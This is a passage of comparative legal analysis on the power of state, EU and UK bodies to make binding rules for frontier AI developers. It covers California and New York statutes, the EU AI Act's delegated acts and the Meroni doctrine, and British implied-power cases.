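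The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead has the Department of Technology review the main definitions each year and send recommendations to the legislature. The Department cannot change the numbers in those definitions itself. It must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law applied to it, and whether outsiders could verify that it did. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition that suits the act's purposes. Most California bills take effect in the January after they are signed, so even a recommendation the legislature adopted promptly in 2027 would normally change the law only in 2028. Elected members therefore decide whom the law covers, but updating it takes at least a year in a fast-moving field.

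SB 53 expressly authorizes only narrow regulations. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's. If it doesn't follow that standard, it violates California law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California, but only against developers that had chosen to follow it.

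California accepts implied rulemaking power more readily than Florida does. Its Office of Administrative Law, which reviews most state regulations before they take effect, allows an agency to infer authority to make rules from a statute that gives it a power those rules would help it use. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a system for reporting incidents, so a regulation on how to file a report would probably be safe. A regulation requiring cyber tests would not be, because the act leaves each developer to describe its own way of assessing risk. Legislators also gave that office one small power expressly, which makes it harder to argue that they granted a much larger one by implication.

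### The two California laws of September 2026

SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law on the same day, concern the people who check AI systems rather than the developers. Both laws put the Government Operations Agency in charge.

AB 1405 has the clearer grant. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), lets the agency adopt regulations that are "reasonably necessary to effectuate the purposes" of the act. From 2029, auditors must register before carrying out audits covered by the act. They must also follow any further professional standards the agency adopts on matters such as independence and competence. An auditor that breaks the act can lose its registration. The grant is much stronger than a bare "rules and regulations" clause because it comes with a named subject and a sanction. Licensed accountants can satisfy some of the requirements by following their own profession's standards.

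SB 813 is harder to classify. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to develop, by 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must publish the criteria and revise them as technology changes, but the act does not mention adopting regulations. Earlier versions did, assigning that job first to the Attorney General and then to a new safety commission, according to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version in which the commission would also have set a minimum compliance standard for assessing AI systems.

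A court might infer from this history that legislators removed the rulemaking power on purpose, especially since AB 1405 contains an express rulemaking clause. But California forbids agencies to apply general criteria that they have not adopted as regulations, a practice lawyers call underground regulation. If the agency only posts its criteria online and then rejects an applicant, the applicant can argue that the criteria are void. The duty to develop criteria is therefore probably best read as implying the power to adopt those criteria as regulations, but no other rulemaking power.

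The dispute would matter less to developers, because SB 813 does not make any of them hire a verifier.

### New York's general grant

New York went further with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amended act gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes this as power to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. According to Davis Polk, the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reports, much as California's Office of Emergency Services can.

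Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the New York office's authority "broad", which is a fair description of the wording. That authority makes the office the closest thing any of the three states has to a frontier-AI rulemaker, but the office can only implement the act, which is mostly about transparency. The same article quotes Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment dealt with that partly by copying California's more detailed wording.

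Illinois gave its agency lesser powers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act requires independent audits of large developers, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's act does. The audit and framework duties begin in 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, but only the Attorney General can sue to enforce it. Large developers must send the agency summaries of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the agency must agree to any alternative schedule, whereas in California the developer chooses it. The agency could not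 use its powers over fees and schedules to require a cyber test.

### A cyber-testing rule under *Boreali*

Suppose the New York office issued a rule barring large developers from releasing a frontier model until it passes the office's cyber tests. The office would cite its power to implement the act, and a developer would challenge the rule under *Boreali*.

The office would do well on expertise, because choosing cyber tests is technical work, unlike deciding which restaurants may allow smoking, and the Department has enforced cybersecurity rules for financial companies since 2017. The office would still need staff who know how to evaluate AI models. It could also cite the Court of Appeals' 2022 decision upholding the Department's rule on life insurance sales, although the Department had regulated insurance for decades.

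Whether the office would be trading safety against another public goal depends on how it wrote the rule. Exempting developers that release their weights openly, in order to help academic research, would be such a trade, like the Health Council's exemptions. A rule that covered every large developer equally would look less like one. But deciding how much danger justifies keeping a useful product off the market would still be a policy choice, and the act sets no threshold to guide it.

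The rule would probably fail because the legislature has already passed and then withdrawn a stricter limit on deploying models. The act requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it does not make release depend on the state's approval. The bill legislators passed in 2025 came closer to that, since it would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the official text published by the New York State Senate, the amendment replaced that whole article with one modelled on California's law and left out the ban. Legislators in *Boreali* had only failed to agree on a policy, whereas here they agreed on one and then withdrew it, so a court is unlikely to let an agency put it back.

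The office would have a good chance of defending a more modest rule that required developers to state in their published reports which cyber tests they had run, how they ran them and what the results were. Developers already have to summarize their risk assessments, so the rule would add detail to a policy the legislature had chosen. It is less clear whether the office could require every developer to run a particular test, even without setting a pass mark. The office could argue that the requirement made the reports comparable, and developers could reply that the act lets them choose their own methods.

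### What federal preemption would do

Congress could remove any of these powers by preempting state law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. A state agency's rule depends on the statute that authorizes it, so if Congress preempted part of the RAISE Act, any rules made under that part would also lose their force. SB 53 expressly yields to federal preemption, but federal law could override it even without that provision.

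The effect would depend on the kind of preemption Congress chose. The three-year block on state AI laws that Doug Fiefia criticised would stop states from applying their statutes without repealing them. If such a block began in early 2027, it would still be in effect when California's auditor registry opens in 2029. New York's office could perhaps draft rules during the block, but it could not enforce them against developers.

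A permanent clause tied to a federal safety regime would do more lasting damage to the states' powers. If Congress barred state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would probably lose their main duties, along with the power to make rules about them. AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors, although they would have fewer state requirements to audit. The FRONTIER Act's effect on the states will depend on its final text. If Congress instead set a federal minimum that states could add to, the powers to accept federal incident-reporting standards would become more useful, because they would spare developers from reporting the same incident under two sets of requirements.

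President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. He signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, little more than a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and asked the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override state laws. The order itself displaces no state statute. The FCC has no express power over AI developers, so its standard would face the same objection that defeated the agency in the Louisiana telephone case.

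## Who may make binding AI rules in the European Union?

Under the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union and its legislature may act only within the limits of the powers that member states have given the Union in the treaties. The states keep all other powers. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can therefore make a binding rule on frontier AI only if a treaty article lets the Union legislate on the subject and an EU statute gives the Commission power to make the rule. The German and French constitutions separately limit rulemaking by those countries' own ministries.

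The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, passed the AI Act in 2024. No treaty article mentions AI, so they relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets them harmonise national laws to make the single market work. This power has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, partly because banning it on café ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between member states. The AI Act is easier to justify under Article 114 because it creates one set of conditions for selling a model in place of up to 27 national ones.

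The treaties also leave national security to the member states, so the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to use the act against a model that its developer never releases.

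### Delegated and implementing acts

Article 290 TFEU allows a statute to give the Commission power to adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of that statute. The statute must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Because the treaty requires this express grant, an EU court cannot find a power to adopt delegated acts in a statute that does not mention one, whereas a US court can consider whether a vague clause implies a power to make rules.

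Member states normally carry out EU law themselves, but where a law needs uniform conditions across the Union, Article 291 has the legislature give the Commission power to set them through implementing acts. A committee of national officials votes on each draft, and Parliament has no veto. Under the usual "examination procedure", a large enough majority against the draft stops the Commission from adopting it, unless an appeal committee lets it through. An implementing act can spell out what a statute already requires but cannot amend or supplement it, as the Court confirmed in 2014 in a case about an EU job-search network. In another 2014 case, on fees for registering biocides, the Court said it would overturn the legislature's choice between delegated and implementing acts only for a manifest error.

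Article 290 requires the "essential elements" of an area to stay in the statute. The Court applied this rule in 2012 to rules on sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. A statute had let the Council adopt additional measures on border surveillance. The Council used this power to let border guards stop and search ships and take the people on board to countries outside the Union. Parliament sued and won. The Court held that only the legislature could authorise such measures, because they involved political choices and interfered with fundamental rights.

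EU law probably limits delegation more strictly than the US nondelegation doctrine does, because the EU legislature cannot delegate an essential element of a law even if it provides an intelligible principle to guide the decision. A statute that let the Commission decide whether frontier models should need a licence would probably be invalid, even if it listed the factors to consider.

### Why EU agencies get so little power

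The Union has more than thirty specialised agencies, covering subjects such as medicines, chemicals and aviation safety. Most of them give opinions, decide individual cases or prepare drafts for the Commission to adopt. Articles 290 and 291 do not mention agencies, and the Court was wary of delegation to outside bodies long before those articles existed.

In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap iron. It left much of the work to two private bodies, which calculated how much each steel company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court ruled for the company. It held that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic policy. It added that the Authority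 must make any delegation by express decision.

In *Romano* (1981), a Belgian office had chosen the exchange rate for calculating a worker's pension by following a decision by a committee of national social security officials. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt acts having the force of law. The committee's decisions could help pension offices but did not bind them. Together, the two cases suggested that an EU agency could never make a general rule binding on companies.

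The Court relaxed this position in 2014, in case C-270/12. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that this gave an agency too much discretion and bypassed Articles 290 and 291. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies first and review its measures at least every three months. The Court also rejected the broad reading of *Romano*, because the modern treaties let people challenge agencies' acts "of general application", which implies that agencies can adopt them. ESMA used the power in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, to halve the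 size at which investors had to report short positions.

How much discretion an agency may now have is debatable. Deciding whether something threatens financial stability takes considerable judgment, so the Court may have loosened *Meroni* more than it admitted. Even so, the conditions on ESMA's power were central to the Court's reasoning. The EU could perhaps give a separate AI safety agency the power to suspend a model's release briefly in a defined emergency, but probably not a general power to write safety standards for the industry.

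### The powers the Court will imply

The Court sometimes infers powers that no text expressly grants. The leading case is *Germany and others v Commission* (281/85 and joined cases, 1987). The treaty then in force gave the Commission the task of promoting cooperation between member states on social matters, by means such as studies and consultations. In 1985 the Commission ordered governments to notify it of draft measures on workers from outside the Community and to discuss them with it. Five governments sued, arguing that the treaty gave the Commission no power to issue binding decisions on the subject.

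The Court held that a provision giving the Commission a specific task also gives it the powers that are "indispensable" for carrying out that task, since the provision would otherwise be wholly ineffective. The Commission could hardly arrange consultations if governments could refuse to take part or to send it any information. But the Court also held that the Commission could not use the procedure to make national measures conform to Community policy, because a duty to consult does not include the power to decide the outcome. The Commission also could not extend the procedure to the cultural integration of migrants, which was too remote from the social matters in the treaty. It adopted a narrower decision in 1988.

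The case is of limited use to an AI regulator because the implied power bound governments rather than companies and covered only notification and consultation. Under the same reasoning, an EU body told to "monitor" frontier models might be able to ask member states what they know, but it could not order developers to pass a cyber test, because it could monitor models without that power.

The Court went further in a competition case, *Camera Care* (1980). A British camera retailer had asked the Commission to make the manufacturer Hasselblad resume supplies while the Commission investigated its complaint. The statute let the Commission order a company to end an infringement but did not mention temporary orders. The Court implied a power to issue them, because a final decision could be useless if the retailer had gone out of business by then. It allowed only urgent, temporary measures within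 the limits of what the Commission could order in its final decision. In both cases, the Court added only the powers the Commission needed to do a defined job it already had.

### The AI Office is part of the Commission

The AI Act avoids most of the *Meroni* problem by not creating an agency. The Commission set up the European AI Office in January 2024 within its own digital department. Article 3(47) of the act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. When the act lets the Office order an inspection or impose a fine, the power legally belongs to the Commission, and a developer that objects must sue the Commission in the EU courts.

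The Office therefore has no rulemaking power of its own. Its staff can draft a delegated act, but the Commission has to adopt it. This arrangement lets the legislature give the Commission more discretion than it could give an agency, but it makes the Office somewhat less independent, because the officials who supervise frontier developers answer to politicians who also want Europe to build more AI. Moving the Office into an independent agency would reduce that conflict, but *Meroni* would then limit the choices it could make.

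In July 2026 the legislature expanded the Office's enforcement role through an amending statute, the Digital Omnibus on AI (official text on EUR-Lex). The statute gives the Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can enter business premises, demand access to these systems and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. According to a recital, which explains the text without itself creating duties, the Office may not cite a general power to get around specific limits the act sets on a related power.

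### What the Commission may change

The act itself imposes the main duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. They must evaluate these models (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Commission can make or change rules on the following points.

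| Article | What the Commission may do | Form | Acts known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51(3) | Change the computing threshold for systemic risk, and add benchmarks and indicators | Delegated act | None |
| 52(4) | Update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model below the threshold | Delegated act | None |
| 53(5) | Set methods for measuring matters such as training computation and energy use | Delegated act | None |
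| 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII, which list the required documentation | Delegated act | None |
| 56(9) | Replace an inadequate code of practice with common rules | Implementing act | None |
| 68(1) | Set up a scientific panel of independent experts | Implementing act | Regulation 2025/454 |
| 92(6) and 101(6) | Set procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines | Implementing act | Regulation 2026/1755 |

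The Commission cannot use any of these articles to add a new duty to Article 55. For example, it could not use a delegated act to forbid a model's release until the model passes a government test. It could probably amend Annex XI to make developers document their cyber tests in more detail, since the annex already covers evaluation results and adversarial testing.

Article 56(9) comes closest to giving the Commission power over the tests themselves. It lets the Commission adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if no code of practice was ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Such rules could perhaps name a particular cyber test, because Article 55 already requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. But a code was ready in time and the Commission has accepted it, so the Commission would have to reverse that assessment before using the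 power.

The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, a phrase whose legal effect was never clear. The Omnibus removed that power because, according to its recital, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

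Technical standards are another route, but a slow one. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Without such a request, the Commission also cannot use Article 41 to write its own "common specifications" for these models. It may do so only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something unsuitable.

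### The procedural rules of July 2026

The Commission has used its power under Articles 92 and 101. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials were drafting a single procedural act in December 2025. CMS (2026) reported that the draft was open for public comment from 12 March to 9 April. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 20 July as the date the Commission adopted the act and 10 August as the date it took effect. This mostly procedural measure therefore took at least eight months.

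*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) still gives European Commission officials considerable practical power. When evaluating a model, they may ask for its weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the officials tested. Outside experts may do the work, but the Commission must examine their ties to AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

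Article 5(3) of the regulation is harder to justify. It lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. But the provisions the Commission cited as its authority, Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, mention only detailed arrangements, conditions and procedural safeguards. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly empowers the Commission to order interim measures against large online platforms. A developer could argue that Article 5(3) adds a new power to the AI Act, which an implementing act cannot do.

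Article 93 of the act already lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and failure to comply can lead to a fine. Citing *Camera Care*, the Commission could reasonably argue that a temporary order merely protects its ability to use that power. This argument seems strong enough to justify a short pause while officials evaluate a dangerous model. It would be much weaker if the Commission held back one model after another until each developer satisfied its officials, because that would amount to a licensing scheme the legislature never enacted. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a developer that received such an order could still ask the court to disregard Article 5(3) as unlawful.

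The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a developer's global turnover or €15 million. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to its late-August requests for information about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law.

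### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission needs much less authority to explain the law than to change it. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which models the act covers. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the guidelines use 10^23 training operations in deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. If a developer makes a smaller model by distilling or compressing a larger one, the guidelines also count the computation used to train the larger model.

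The 10^23 figure has a different legal status from the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The legislature put 10^25 in the act, so the Commission needs a delegated act to change it. The Commission set 10^23 in its own guidelines, which it can revise without asking Parliament or the Council. But a court can reject that figure if it interprets the act differently. The guidelines still restrict the Commission to some extent, because EU courts expect it to follow its own published policy or give good reasons for departing from it.

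The Commission cannot get around the limits on its powers by calling a rule "guidance". In 1991 the Court annulled a Commission "code of conduct" on fraud in EU regional funding because it imposed reporting duties on governments beyond those in the underlying statute. In 1997 the Court annulled a Commission communication on pension funds for similar reasons. A guideline that required every developer to run a named cyber test, and treated failure to run it as an infringement, could be challenged on the same grounds.

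The code of practice for general-purpose models avoids this problem by being voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Commission confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

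A developer that refuses to sign the code must still obey Articles 53 and 55, but has to show by other means that it complies. A signatory that ignores part of the code does not automatically break the law, since the Commission can fine it only for infringing the act or defying a request made under it. Breaking a commitment would still be evidence against the developer in a dispute about whether it had met its legal duties. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the developer made under the code.

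In practice the code can look much like law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the text, as a lawyer would with a statute, and ends with a detailed checklist. A cautious developer will probably follow the checklist whether or not it is binding, but its legal status would matter to a developer that disagreed with it and was prepared to go to court.

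### Moving the 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to carry systemic risk. Suppose the Commission wanted to raise the threshold to 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The process would run as follows:

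1. The Commission establishes that technical developments make the change necessary. The act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. These can point in opposite directions, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.
2. It consults experts from the member states and sends Parliament and the Council the same documents at the same time. It would normally also publish the draft for four weeks of public comment.
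3. The Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
4. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. They can block the act but cannot rewrite it.
5. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act and the new threshold takes effect. This can happen sooner if both say in advance that they will not object.

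Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though this would not undo delegated acts already in force. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either opposes this.

If the Commission raised the threshold, it could still apply the extra duties to a model below 10^26 that met the criteria in Annex XIII. It would do so by designating the model individually, under the provision that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If it instead lowered the threshold, developers of newly covered models would have to notify it within two weeks. Pinsent Masons notes that a developer may then argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejected that argument, the developer could challenge the decision in court.

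A developer could also challenge the new threshold by arguing that deciding whom the strictest rules cover is an essential element. A similar dispute followed the Volkswagen emissions scandal, when the Commission introduced road tests for diesel cars but let them emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides at first and 1.5 times later. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no power to relax a limit set by the legislature. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022, but only because the cities had no right to sue.

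The AI Act gives the Commission a better defence because it expressly allows changes to the threshold. The preamble also lists the threshold among the matters that the legislature meant to delegate (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 173*). The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the threshold is only a convenient way to identify them. Raising it to 10^26 would therefore probably survive a legal challenge, but cutting it to 10^22 probably would not, because the lower threshold would cover many models nowhere near the frontier. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. That gives the Commission more room to defend a change but makes the limits of its power harder to predict.

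The Commission does not appear to have started this process by December 2026. Although Article 51(3) is worded as a duty, a court would be unlikely to enforce it soon. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission over its failure to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the statute in that case set a deadline. Article 51(3) requires action only "when necessary", which leaves the Commission much more room to wait.

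Parliament and the Council could also change the threshold themselves, and they can move quickly when they agree. They adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, while the original AI Act took more than three years. A delegated act could also take about eight months if the objection period ran for the full six months, but it has the advantage that Parliament and the Council need not vote for it.

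## How do the United Kingdom, Canada and India treat implied power?

The United Kingdom, Canada and India start from an old English rule that the executive cannot bind private people unless a statute authorizes it. In all three, ministers usually lead a majority in the legislature, so a government that lacks a power can often get it by passing an act. Their courts differ on how much power to read into an act. British courts let a public body do whatever is reasonably incidental to its functions, except coerce outsiders. Canadian courts have asked whether an unstated power is a practical necessity. Indian courts, unlike British courts, also limit what a legislature may delegate.

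### The king's proclamations

The England and Wales High Court's *Case of Proclamations* records that in September 1610 ministers of James I asked the judge Sir Edward Coke whether the king could forbid new buildings in and around London by proclamation. Coke consulted other judges and answered that the king could not use a proclamation to "change any part of the common law, or statute law" or to create a new offence.

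Falcon Chambers, a set of London barristers, points out that the Case of Proclamations was hardly a case, since nobody argued it in court. The king seems to have taken little notice of it, and the report stayed unpublished for 47 years. But it is still good law, and the UK Supreme Court quoted Coke in 2017 when it ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament to begin leaving the European Union. A prime minister who forbade the release of untested frontier models, with no statute to rely on, would be in the same position as James I.

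### What a British body may do without express words

In *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), two railway companies had agreed to supply rolling stock to a third, although no act mentioned such a contract. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed it. Lord Selborne held that courts should permit whatever is fairly "incidental to, or consequential upon" the things Parliament has authorised, unless Parliament has forbidden it.

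Incidental power has limits even when both sides have agreed to a contract. A London council entered into interest rate swaps, contracts whose value depends on interest rates, and began losing heavily when rates rose. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council*, the House of Lords held that the swaps were outside the council's powers, so the banks could not enforce them. Lord Templeman said that a power is not incidental merely because it is "convenient or desirable or profitable".

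A public body needs clearer legal authority to charge outsiders. In *Regina v Richmond Upon Thames London Borough Council*, a council had charged developers for advice before they applied for planning permission. Lord Lowry held that a power to charge must come from express words or "necessary implication", a stricter test than whether the charge is reasonable or incidental. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judges refused to make an exception for optional services. A statutory AI regulator that offered developers optional cyber tests would therefore need Parliament's authority to charge for them.

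The most useful modern case for an AI regulator is the UK Supreme Court's *New London College Limited v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). Colleges needed a government licence to sponsor students from outside Europe. The conditions were in a long guidance document that the Home Secretary had never put before Parliament, and the Immigration Act 1971 did not mention sponsor licences. Two colleges that had lost or been refused a licence argued that the whole system was unlawful.

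The colleges lost. Lord Sumption reasoned that a minister responsible for immigration control must have ancillary powers, including a power to vet sponsors. But without specific statutory authority, he said, she could not adopt measures that were "coercive" or infringed other people's legal rights. He thought the licensing system was lawful because no college had to join. Lord Carnwath agreed with the result but tied the power more closely to a specific statutory duty to admit students.

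The judges also briefly discussed whether the British government has a "third source" of power, apart from statute and the royal prerogative, for ordinary business such as signing contracts. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source”* (2013) called this exchange largely academic, since both judges found the authority in the act. Even if the third source exists, it would not let a minister command a developer. It may help explain how the AI Security Institute can test models by agreement without a statute of its own.

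Lord Sumption's view of coercion is rather formal. He accepted that a college with many foreign students might be unable to survive without a licence, but he still treated the licence conditions as terms of a voluntary scheme. On that reasoning, a British minister running a lawful scheme to give AI developers public computing power could probably make cyber tests a condition of joining, however badly the developers needed it. She could not apply that condition to a developer that stayed out.

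British courts have occasionally implied a power to make rules. The Immigration Act required the Home Secretary to lay her immigration rules before Parliament but did not expressly empower her to make any. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the duty to lay the rules implied the power to make them. The act already barred most foreigners from entering without permission, so the rules only determined who would get it. In a companion case, the court held that any requirement that a migrant had to meet to avoid refusal counted as a rule, so the minister could not bypass Parliament by putting such a requirement in a separate document.

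An AI act might therefore imply a power to make rules on testing if it required a regulator to publish "its rules on testing" and banned the release of models that failed them. A duty to promote safety would not alone imply that power, because it would not presuppose that rules exist.

### Ministers' regulations and a regulator's rules

British statutes normally avoid arguments about implied power by expressly granting rulemaking power to a minister or regulator. The best-known regulator with a very broad grant is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms.

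| | Regulations made by a minister | Rules made by the FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual grant | Power over subjects named in the act | Power to make rules that advance the FCA's objectives |
| Who must obey | Anyone the act allows the regulations to cover | Firms authorised to do financial business |
| Parliament's role | It can usually reject them but not amend them | It does not vote on them |
| Consultation | Required only by some acts | Normally required, with an analysis of costs and benefits |

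Section 137A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which the Financial Services Act 2012 added, lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) make rules for authorised firms that "appear to the FCA to be necessary or expedient" to advance one or more of its operational objectives. These are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. The FCA can fine a firm that breaks its rules, and in some cases customers can sue for their losses. It can also issue guidance under a separate section. The FCA lists the sections it is using at the start of its legal instruments, so firms can more easily see where each power comes from.

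The words "appear to the FCA" give the regulator wide discretion. A court would still ask whether a rule served one of the listed objectives and whether the FCA had acted rationally, but it would be reluctant to overrule the FCA on whether the rule was needed. Section 137A leaves much less room than a general US grant of rulemaking power to argue that the legislature meant to authorize only procedural rules.

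The power can be this broad because Parliament and ministers decide who is subject to it. The 2000 act forbids anyone to carry on a regulated financial activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption, and the Treasury decides by order which activities count. The FCA cannot use section 137A to regulate a company that needs no authorisation. Parliament has also spelled out some of the more intrusive powers. Better Regulation's *Power of FCA to make rules restricting charges for claims management services* reproduces a provision confirming that the general power includes banning certain charges by firms that pursue compensation claims for customers. Parliament may have included it only out of caution, but a drafter who wanted an AI regulator to control prices would be wise to include a similar provision.

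An AI version could forbid anyone to release a frontier model without authorisation, let a minister define "frontier model" by regulations, and let a regulator make whatever rules for authorised developers it considered necessary to prevent a list of catastrophic harms. That power would easily cover a compulsory cyber test. Parliament would require authorisation but leave the regulator to decide what developers must do to keep it. The democratic objection is stronger than it is for ministers' regulations, because no elected person would have to approve the tests.

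### Henry VIII clauses

A Henry VIII clause lets a minister amend an act of Parliament by regulations. The name refers to the Statute of Proclamations of 1539, which gave the king's proclamations the force of law. Parliament repealed the statute immediately after his death (Lall and Hall 2017, *The Powers That May Be*). The name is somewhat misleading, because the 1539 statute protected existing acts and the common law.

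A computing threshold in an AI statute gives lawmakers a strong reason to include a Henry VIII clause. If Parliament set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let a minister change it, that power would be a narrow Henry VIII clause. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives the Commission a similar power, and California's legislators declined to give one to the state's Department of Technology. A broader clause allowing a minister to amend "any provision" of the act could let her remove the testing duty.

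The main objection to these clauses is that they let ministers change laws that Parliament debated line by line, using a procedure that involves little debate and usually allows no amendments. The House of Commons has not voted down any secondary legislation since 1979. Governments reply that Parliament would otherwise have to spend scarce time amending an act whenever its technical details changed. This is a good reason to let ministers update a computing threshold, but it hardly justifies letting them decide whether developers need a licence.

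British courts cannot strike down a Henry VIII clause, because they cannot invalidate an act of Parliament, but they can read the clause narrowly. One statute let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for courts, vary or omit the services for which people could get legal aid, and he tried to use it to exclude people who failed a residence test. In 2016 the Supreme Court held unanimously that this power did not let him exclude a group of people for reasons unrelated to the services. By the same logic, a power to adjust a computing threshold would probably not let a minister exempt British companies from it.

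The UK has not yet had to make these choices for frontier AI. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would have required a minister to create an AI Authority by regulations. Existing regulators apply their own statutes to AI within their sectors, but none has a general power over the release of frontier models.

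### Canada's test of practical necessity

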